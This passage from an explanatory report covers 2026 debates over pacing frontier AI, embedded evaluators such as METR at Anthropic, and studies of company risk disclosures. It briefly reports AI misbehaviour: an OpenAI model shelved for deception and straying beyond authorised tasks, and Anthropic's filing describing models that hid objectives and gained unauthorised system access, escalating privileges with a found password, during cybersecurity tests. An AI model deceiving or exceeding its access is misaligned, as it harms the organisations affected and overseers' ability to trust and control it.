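3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, especially China's, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying it.

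Only the first step bound Anthropic immediately. Amodei needed rivals to cooperate on the second and governments on the third. He also warned that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a pact to develop AI more slowly might look like such an agreement. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse and set out how companies could hold safety talks in the meantime. Companies probably don't need an exemption to compare methods for testing models, but an agreement on when each may train its next model is much closer to what the law forbids.

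Amodei had not signed the pause letter of 2023, and he now wrote that a pause had made little sense then. He said the question was always "*What would you do with the extra time?*" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If a slowdown gave researchers an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, he thought they could use it to greatly reduce the risk.

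That is a good answer to anyone who wanted a pause in 2023 for alignment research, but a weaker one to the letter itself, whose signatories wanted time to write shared safety rules. Companies could have written those rules without powerful models to study, and in September 2026 they still had not. Amodei also said that pacing would give the public more time to deliberate about how to use AI, an argument he could have made just as well three years earlier.

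### Which leaders agreed, and on what

Altman replied within hours that he agreed with Amodei about pacing and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators access like an employee's. In a post quoted in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026), he promised "more to share soon" but gave no date. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Other executives took longer to respond or disagreed. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), published four days after the essay, reports their positions.

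| Leader | A coordinated slowdown | Preferred check on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | For | Embedded evaluators, then law |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | For | Embedded evaluators and national safety requirements |
| Elon Musk, xAI and SpaceX | For | Competitors testing each other's models |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | For, with details to settle | A standards body paid for by the industry |
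| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomes deliberate pacing, but not under a few companies' control | Embedded evaluators and wide representation |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Shares the aim of safe development | Objects to treating models like people |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Against | Each company's own judgement, backed by liability |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Against | The market |

Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping. Progress would stay rapid, he wrote, but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring models and making a documented case for their safety both have significant costs. He was describing a slowdown as a side effect of safety work, which falls short of an agreed limit on speed. His colleague Chris Lehane had gone further a few days earlier, writing that OpenAI would support international methods for deciding "when and how development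 should slow or stop". Lehane also proposed federal rules on testing and incident reports, and shared measures of how close AI was to improving itself.

Musk doubted that officials could judge whether a model was safe to release. In an interview that summer, he suggested letting competitors examine each new model for a week or two, since they understand the technology and have an incentive to find faults. They would also have an incentive to exaggerate the faults and to learn whatever they could about the model, so a neutral party would have to settle disputes.

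Hassabis called Amodei's direction "correct for meeting this critical moment". Earlier in the year he had proposed his own standards body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. He thought industry money would probably be necessary to attract good staff and pay for large-scale testing. The comparison makes the idea look slightly stronger than it is, because the stockbrokers' regulator can fine its members and bar them from the business, and a government agency oversees it. Without similar powers, a body funded by AI companies would be very vulnerable to regulatory capture.

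Nadella liked both pacing and embedded evaluators but insisted that the effort "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". He wanted academics, other countries and the wider industry involved. Suleyman criticised Anthropic, arguing that controlling something cleverer than all of humanity was already hard and that encouraging people to see Claude as humanlike added to the danger.

Zuckerberg wrote that every laboratory had "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, and could slow down on its own if needed. He added that companies that caused harm would face significant liability. Huang thought that market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws".

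Liability discourages some harms, especially those a court can trace to one company and the company can afford to pay for. A botnet that did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage might bankrupt its maker, and the threat of a lawsuit gives a company no further reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay. Zuckerberg's argument also leaves out the competitive pressure that Altman and Amodei described. Any company can slow down alone, but in February Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because it did not want to be the only company pausing.

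### Replies from governments

Donald Trump responded on September 13, telling reporters during a visit to his golf course in Ireland that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen. He conceded that "we could put guardrails", but his main concern was staying ahead of China, because "whoever wins AI wins". In October 2025, David Sacks, as Trump's adviser on AI, had dismissed Anthropic's warnings as fear-mongering meant to win favourable regulation.

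Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, drew the opposite conclusion from Coxon's resignation. He said the people building AI admitted that it could threaten humanity's future, and that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders went further than Amodei, who wanted slower progress but opposed a halt.

Beijing also criticized Amodei for what it saw as a call to curb China's AI, according to a headline on ABC7's site. Amodei had made his third step harder by seeking China's cooperation on safety while also wanting the United States to keep advanced chips from it. The two positions are compatible, since a rival with fewer chips is less able to cheat on an agreement. But a Chinese official could fairly reply that the Americans were asking both sides to slow down after arranging to stay ahead. The two governments did agree in September to set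 up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded.

On September 29, sixteen days after Trump's remarks, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The commitments are voluntary. They include working with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

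On December 3 the White House set deadlines for the accord. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Meta and Nvidia agreed even though Zuckerberg and Huang had rejected a coordinated slowdown. This did not require them to change their minds, since an auditor can check a company's work without limiting its pace.

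One discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, comes closer to Amodei's second step. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if it passed in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, well after the months that worried Amodei.

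### OpenAI's shelved model and its dismissed researchers

OpenAI acted first. On September 28 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal gave more detail, describing more deception and trouble keeping the model within authorised tasks.

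Giving up a planned release in a close race loses a company money and customers, so this is better evidence of caution than Altman's post. It may not have been pacing, however, because OpenAI could keep improving its technology during the few weeks before it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases, and slower releases may be all Altman meant by pacing. But the risk Amodei emphasised arises before release, when a company uses a model for its own research.

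On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

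Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. The timing was still awkward, because four weeks earlier Altman had promised evaluators access like an employee's, and Amodei had given METR as his example of a suitable organisation. Such access is of little use if employees think they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator in the wrong way.

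### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team the promised access. Six researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It could not veto METR's publications, but it could require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data or details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR could say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's agents.

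The first large result appeared on November 5. METR had begun eleven weeks of work at Anthropic on August 12, a month before Amodei's essay, so the promise partly extended an existing arrangement. The work took the equivalent of only about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

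METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based largely on an index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

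METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. Amodei's first reason for pacing therefore has some outside support, since progress at his company did speed up and AI was probably the main cause. His word "drastically" is harder to confirm, because METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, though the categories for removal may have been narrow. Anthropic said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", a motive equally reasonable for a company that wants the field to slow down or one that wants to keep its trade secrets. METR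 did publish its highest-level conclusions freely, along with a table of what it could and could not discuss.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic publicly, which shows that its role as an evaluator was more than a formality. Anthropic had assessed the risks of automated AI research in August, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already.

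Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can embarrass Anthropic, but it cannot fine the company or stop it from training a model. Amodei would probably accept the point, since he wanted governments to require evaluators.

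### Who should make the decisions

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf granted that Amodei might be sincere but still thought the industry should not regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares amid talk of a $30 trillion market. He wrote that Amodei was very concerned about AI, but not enough to delay the sale.

Google's founders had warned in 2004 that shareholders push companies towards short-term results, and Anthropic was taking on that pressure just as it said it needed more patience. Delaying the share sale would not, however, have made any model safer by itself. Anthropic's shares began trading in November.

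The argument about control widened on November 25, when Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, said humans should stay in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic said it trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

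Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction is sound, and a self-driving car does make life-critical decisions without governing anyone. But the distinction is harder to apply to AI research. Designing an experiment is a task, but if AI designs nearly all of them, chooses between the results and trains its successor, people could lose control of the technology's direction without ever deciding to give it up. Amodei's next proposal dealt with that possibility.

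### A two-week wait and a six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei called for a five-part federal law. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance, and provide for pacing the frontier as a whole.

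He wanted the law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. This also answered Zuckerberg, because Amodei wrote that liability alone would not ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him on both points. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi, who had criticised Amodei's January essay at length.)

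Anthropic also reported two new steps. Under an experimental waiting period, it will not use any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" for research aimed at making future models more capable until 14 days after training. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment work. No security incident prompted the delay, as Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

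The mathematician Olle Häggström harshly criticised the 14 days. After the first essay, he had compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei to a passenger who proposes slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when the driver needs to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he wrote that 50 had been too generous and that 85 was more accurate.

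The arithmetic mostly supports him. If Anthropic trains *n* more models before AI reaches some dangerous level, and waits *w* days after each one, then

longest possible delay = *n* × *w*

Häggström assumed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations would be enough. Amodei proposed a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days for the law, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

| Wait after each model | Longest delay over six models |
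|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 84 days, or 12 weeks |
| 60 days (shortest proposed for law) | 360 days, or about a year |
| 90 days (longest proposed for law) | 540 days, or about a year and a half |

In September Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two. The legal version could gain about a year, while Anthropic's own version would gain less. Both would gain less time in practice, because researchers can keep working with older models during the wait. The wording also lets Anthropic decide which models advance the frontier and which research is aimed at capabilities. Still, Amodei called it only "a first small step", and a company that has already waited briefly will find it harder to claim that a longer wait is impossible.

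The six-week delay was the bigger sacrifice of the two. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would lose almost half its lead. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading that day, although one morning's price is weak evidence of what investors thought.

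Mowshowitz raised a more basic problem with Anthropic's case for staying at the front, which rests partly on its influence on other companies through the "race to the top". Amodei conceded in a footnote to his second essay that a company that isn't leading can still have some of this influence. If so, Anthropic could slow down more than it has and still keep some influence. Amodei answers that stopping would be "both infeasible and undesirable", since it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. This is a much weaker argument against waiting two months instead of two weeks than it is against stopping.

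### Which promises can outsiders check?

| Promise or act | Position in early December 2026 | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic takes in embedded evaluators | Done, with results published | Anyone, apart from what Anthropic removes |
| OpenAI takes in embedded evaluators | Promised on September 12 without a date | Anyone, once evaluators publish |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Done, with a later model released in November | The public can see the missed release, but not the test results |
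| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | Under way, from November to January | People who know the original schedule |
| Anthropic waits 14 days after each frontier model | Announced on November 30 | Evaluators who can see how staff use the model |
| Six companies hire outside auditors | Due by December 31 | Anyone, if the companies name them |
| Companies agree on a common limit to the pace | Not agreed | Nobody yet |

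Evaluators can check some of the private promises. Anthropic had not announced when its next model would begin training, so the public can't verify Amodei's claim that it is late. METR's team could compare the date with internal plans and look for capability research during the two-week wait. Investors are another check now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, because shareholders could sue if the company misled them about a delay that mattered to the share price.

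It will be easy to confirm that companies have hired auditors, but this may not mean much. A company could meet the deadline by hiring either a firm that sees only what the company's managers select or a team like METR's. The standards due at the end of January cover the companies' own controls, so the quality of the audits may depend on contracts that the public never reads.

Amodei also made a larger promise in his second essay, that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He named no test result or event that would lead the company to that conclusion. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had broken the promise, because only its leaders know what they believe.

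No company has said how fast AI development would have to be to be too fast. METR's index comes closest to measuring its speed, but it is not precise enough to detect the effect of what Anthropic has done so far. If Anthropic lost six full weeks of progress in a year, its rate of improvement would fall from 1.9 times the earlier rate to about 1.7 times, which is within METR's margin of error of 1.5 to 2.8.

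## What studies of company documents have measured

Most of the evidence so far has been quotations from individual executives, and quotations can be selected to make almost any trend look real. Between August 2025 and the autumn of 2026, four groups of researchers tried to measure trends in company documents by counting. One group studied what OpenAI published over nearly ten years. The other three studied hundreds or thousands of companies, most of which use AI but do not build the most capable models.

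### OpenAI's vocabulary

For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from the news and research pages of OpenAI's website, covering December 2015 to July 2025. They removed footnotes and acknowledgements, grouped related words such as "safe", "safely" and "safety", and counted each year's mentions of 75 concepts. They also read the articles that used any form of the word "ethics". The table gives their totals for four of the concepts.

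| Concept | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | January to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 121 | 64 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

These are raw totals, and a company that publishes twice as many articles will use most words about twice as often. Comparing one word with another avoids this problem. OpenAI wrote "risk" about 16 times for every 100 mentions of "safety" in 2019 and about 56 times in 2024, so "risk" became more common relative to "safety" regardless of the number of articles. After 2022, "alignment" fell from 89 mentions per 100 of "safety" to 6, although the researchers describe it as surging.

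The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 probably explains part of this. A company with millions of ordinary customers has many more reasons to write about safety, including the safety of children, and few of those customers want to read about alignment research. The count does not distinguish articles about child protection from articles about human extinction.

Some words also changed their meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017 and 122 times in 2024, but most of the early mentions referred to a policy in machine learning, which is the rule a program uses to choose its next action. The similar counts therefore don't show a steady interest in government.

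Only 16 of the 424 web articles used any form of "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer whose former job title at Uber included the word. The word appeared in 17 percent of the research publications (31 of 180), which OpenAI wrote mainly for academics, compared with 4 percent of the web articles. Wilfley and colleagues suggest that academic readers and outside co-authors expect some mention of ethics, and two of the three publications that used the word most did have outside co-authors. But a research paper is usually much longer than a web article, so it is more likely to include any given word at least once. A rate per thousand words would have been a fairer comparison.

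The researchers conclude that OpenAI increasingly leaves out the vocabulary of ethics and that this is ethics washing. Their table does not support the first claim, since the web articles never mentioned ethics from 2015 to 2018 and mentioned it seven times in 2024. The second claim is about conduct, which they did not examine. Their finding that OpenAI came to write far more about safety and risk is better supported. Because they followed a single company, the arrival of new firms cannot explain the change.

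### Annual reports in the United States and Britain

Companies with shares listed in the United States file an annual report, the 10-K, that includes a section on risk factors. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 of these reports, from over 7,000 companies, for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". They checked 385 of the matches by hand, and all but two were about AI. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4 percent for 2020 to about 6 percent for 2022 and 43 percent for 2024.

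They did not follow a fixed group of companies, so newcomers could account for some of the rise, but not much of it. If a tenth of the companies in 2024 were new since 2022 and all of them mentioned AI risk, the share among the older companies would still have been (43 − 10) ÷ 0.9, or about 37 percent.

The mentions were short, at an average of 2.7 different sentences per company. To find out what they were about, the researchers read 444 sentences from 50 companies. They chose 20 companies at random, the ten largest technology companies, and 20 that had just begun to list AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. An average report had 11 sentences on legal risks, such as the cost of complying with new AI laws, and 8 on competitive risks. Only 5 concerned harm to society, mostly cyberattacks, fraud and leaks of private data. (A competitive risk often means that a company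 might adopt AI too slowly, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by the dangers of AI.)

None of the 50 companies mentioned the loss of jobs to AI or the possibility of AI acquiring dangerous capabilities. The ten technology companies included Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Tesla. By then, senior people at Google and Microsoft had signed the statement on extinction, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had given similar warnings. The technology companies discussed some harms to society but tended to attribute them to other people's misuse. Meta warned that it might lack "insight into, or control over" what third parties did with AI.

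This does not show that anybody was lying, because the law requires a company to disclose dangers to its business and its shares. Human extinction would be such a danger, but an investor in Tesla could do little with a warning about it. Fifty companies are also a small sample from which to conclude that a subject never comes up.

The British figures are very similar. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used one of Google's Gemini models to classify passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the United Kingdom. In a test on 474 passages that a person had labelled, the model found 97 percent of those about AI risk, but 18 percent of the passages it flagged were about something else. The test may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers reviewed the human labels wherever the model disagreed with them, and no second person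 labelled the passages independently.

They also graded how informative each report was. To count as substantive, a passage had to explain how the danger would arise and give specifics, such as a named system or a measurable target. In their example of a substantive passage, a company sets aside £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with European law by a certain date. A passage that says only that AI regulation "may affect our compliance obligations" does not qualify.

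| Year of publication | Reports that mention AI risk | Reports with mainly substantive passages on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 4.3% |

Reports published in 2025 mostly describe 2024, the last year in the study of American reports, so the figures of 41 and 43 percent cover roughly the same year. Because two groups of researchers reached them using different methods on reports from different countries, an error in either method is unlikely to have produced the rise.

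The low figures for substantive reports are less certain. Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the grade that most of its passages received, so a report with one detailed passage and three vague ones did not count as substantive. The share of reports with at least some useful detail must therefore be higher than 4.3 percent. Still, about 90 percent of the reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025 mostly named a danger without explaining it fully or describing any concrete response.

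British companies named a wider range of dangers than the companies in the American sample. The share of reports mentioning risks to the workforce rose from 0.3 percent in 2020 to 8.5 percent in 2025, and the share mentioning false information generated by AI rose from 0.1 to 10.4 percent. After checking by hand, the researchers found that only four of the 9,821 reports described incidents in which harm had already happened. They think companies report such incidents elsewhere, if at all.

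### Comparing companies with experts

Companies also discuss AI outside their annual reports, in governance policies and on their websites. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected 539 such documents from 200 companies around the world, the 100 largest by market value and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They searched the documents for any acknowledgement of 24 risks from a catalogue kept at MIT. A language model did the first round of coding, and people checked every result.

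Of the 100 largest companies, 32 did not acknowledge any of the risks. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62 percent. Each randomly chosen company stands for nine in that calculation, and the result implies that 65 of them acknowledged nothing:

(32 × 1 + 65 × 9) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 62 percent

About 38 percent of these very large companies acknowledged a risk, compared with 43 percent of all listed American companies. The two figures can both be right because the study of American reports counted legal costs and the fear of falling behind competitors as risks, while most of the 24 risks in the MIT catalogue are harms to people or society.

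In a companion study, 272 experts on AI risk had judged how severe the harm from each risk would be between 2025 and 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. The table shows some of the companies' acknowledgements alongside the five risks the experts judged most severe.

| Risk | Acknowledged by the 100 largest companies | In the experts' top five |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | Yes |
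| Fraud and scams | 29% | No |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | No |
| False information | 16% | Yes |
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or copying itself | 4% | Yes |
| Developers or states racing at the expense of safety | 0% | Yes |
| Concentration of power in whoever controls advanced AI | 0% | Yes |

The researchers measured the overall match with a rank correlation, which would be 1 if companies mentioned the risks in exactly the experts' order of severity and −1 if they mentioned them in the reverse order. The result was −0.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28. This shows that companies do not closely follow the experts' ranking, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that they avoid mentioning the worst dangers.

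Companies would not necessarily emphasize the same AI risks as experts. A food company has little to say about a race between AI developers, and it may know more about discrimination in hiring software. Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if the experts thought their industry was vulnerable to it, by about 7 percentage points for each extra point on a five-point vulnerability scale. The experts chose to study AI's dangers for a living, so they may be more worried than other well-informed people.

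The 13 companies among the largest 100 that build general-purpose AI are harder to excuse. Eleven acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged the risk of misaligned AI, and none acknowledged that competition might lead developers to neglect safety. Within months, Demis Hassabis, who works for one of the world's largest companies, was backing a coordinated slowdown in AI development.

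The study doesn't include OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly traded when the researchers drew their sample in December 2025. Their leaders had warned about AI more than most, so including them might have raised the figures for developers, but it would have barely changed the result for the largest 1,000 companies.

### What AI companies tell investors

A company selling shares to the public for the first time has to describe its risks from scratch. In September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, a Semafor columnist wondered in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how their lawyers would handle the end of civilisation as a risk factor.

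SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which also sells the AI chatbot Grok, had filed its own prospectus in May. The risk factors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) run from page 26 to page 64 and cover rockets as well as AI. SpaceX warned investors that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes could produce misinformation or sexual images of people who had not consented, and could lead to lawsuits and investigations. These harms are serious, but far less severe than the possibility Musk raised with senators in 2023 that AI will kill everyone.

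Anthropic (2026) announced its public filing on October 26. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, risks take up about 94 of roughly 300 pages. The company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that people inside Anthropic shared this concern. It also told investors that:

- its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work
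- its ability to measure how well aligned its models are may decline, because they have become better at hiding their objectives
- the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in an IPO filing. If she is right, SpaceX's filing five months earlier did not go as far. She also reported that Anthropic's risk section had 69,800 words, more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's. But length is a poor measure of danger, since the second-longest section in her comparison, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers.

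Anthropic was more specific about what had already happened, disclosing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One had used a password it found to gain administrator access, then collected more passwords, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. The investors' suit against Alphabet had shown the legal danger of not disclosing such incidents.

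Dario Amodei's public warnings and his company's filing agree on the main point but differ in tone. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, whereas the filing's phrase "could pose" doesn't indicate how likely the danger is. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the filing with what Anthropic's own leaders say. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down both the danger and how much it would give up for safety. Nolan and Mills compared the filing with other companies' prospectuses and were struck that it included the warning at all.

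In the filing, Anthropic also told investors that its success depends on having the best models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop and test safety measures for them. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its competitors if it fails to do so. Five weeks later, Amodei asked for a federal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company can consistently want a law against something that competition forces it to attempt, but the request might have surprised an investor who had read only the prospectus.

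Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but in late November it did so, announcing the six-week delay and the two-week wait. Either the company had understated in the filing what it was prepared to do or it changed its mind, and we can't tell which from the text alone.

Outsiders could not make the same comparison for OpenAI when it took its first step towards selling shares, because it submitted its draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026, as Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

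### Why mentions can rise when beliefs do not

A lawyer deciding whether to add a sentence about AI to an annual report does not need to believe that AI is dangerous. If the sentence costs *c* to write and check, and leaving it out creates a probability *p* of a lawsuit costing *L*, then it is worth adding when

*p* × *L* > *c*

If a sentence costs $1,000 to add and a lawsuit would cost $10 million, the lawyer should add the sentence when leaving it out raises the chance of being sued by more than one in 10,000. One well-publicised case against another company could push thousands of firms past that threshold in the same year. A ready-made paragraph from a law firm would have a similar effect by making the sentence cheaper to add.

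There is some evidence of this sort of caution. The American markets regulator has repeatedly warned companies to describe AI accurately, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the regulator issued guidance on it. Researchers still disagree about whether those disclosures became more useful. In the 2024 reports, 26 percent of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not as part of their business, as one would expect if many mentioned it only as a precaution. Some may also have had good reason to worry about criminals or competitors who use AI.

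The British results suggest the same thing. Companies on London's main market face stricter governance rules than those on AIM, its market for smaller companies. In 2025, 58 percent of main-market reports mentioned AI risk, slightly more than the share that described using AI. On AIM, 30 percent described using AI but only 6 percent mentioned it as a risk. It is unlikely that AIM companies' AI is so much safer, but the difference in rules may not fully explain the gap, because these companies are also smaller and can afford fewer lawyers.

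None of the four studies measured how much wording companies copied. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues thought stock phrases were common but had no systematic way to count them. Jaworski and Sutton rated only about 11 percent of the reports that mentioned AI risk as mainly boilerplate, meaning that the text could have appeared unchanged in any company's report. The other reports could still contain copied text, because even a specific warning, such as one that AI helps criminals write convincing emails, could come from a template used by thousands of companies. Researchers could check for copying by comparing each report with the company's previous one and with its competitors' reports. Earlier studies of American filings have used year-to-year changes to estimate how much of the text is new.

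Part of the increase presumably reflects real new risks that companies take on when they start using AI. The share of British reports that described using AI rose from 14 to 45 percent between 2020 and 2025.

Whether a company mentions a risk is weak evidence of what its managers believe. A seriously worried board may write less than a complacent one, since a detailed admission could help somebody sue. Saeri and colleagues make the related point that outsiders cannot tell a company that manages its risks quietly from one that ignores them. Private documents rarely become public, but they are better evidence. For example, Sam Altman proposed a safety board in his emails, but OpenAI's launch announcement did not mention it.

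## Why companies warn: sincerity, sales, regulation and distraction

Commentators have offered four main explanations for why executives warn about AI's dangers. The executives may believe what they say. They may want to make their products sound powerful. They may want regulations that suit their companies, or they may find a future catastrophe more comfortable to discuss than the harm AI already does. Counting the warnings in company documents does not show why anyone wrote them.

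More than one of these explanations can be true. A frightened researcher may draft a warning that a marketing manager approves because it will not hurt sales, and a lobbyist may then quote it to a senator. But the explanations predict different things about who gives warnings, when they start and what the speaker loses by giving them, so we can test them to some extent.

### Sincerity

Several AI leaders probably mean their warnings. They gave much the same ones when they had nothing to sell, or when they thought no outsider would hear them, and so had little reason to pretend.

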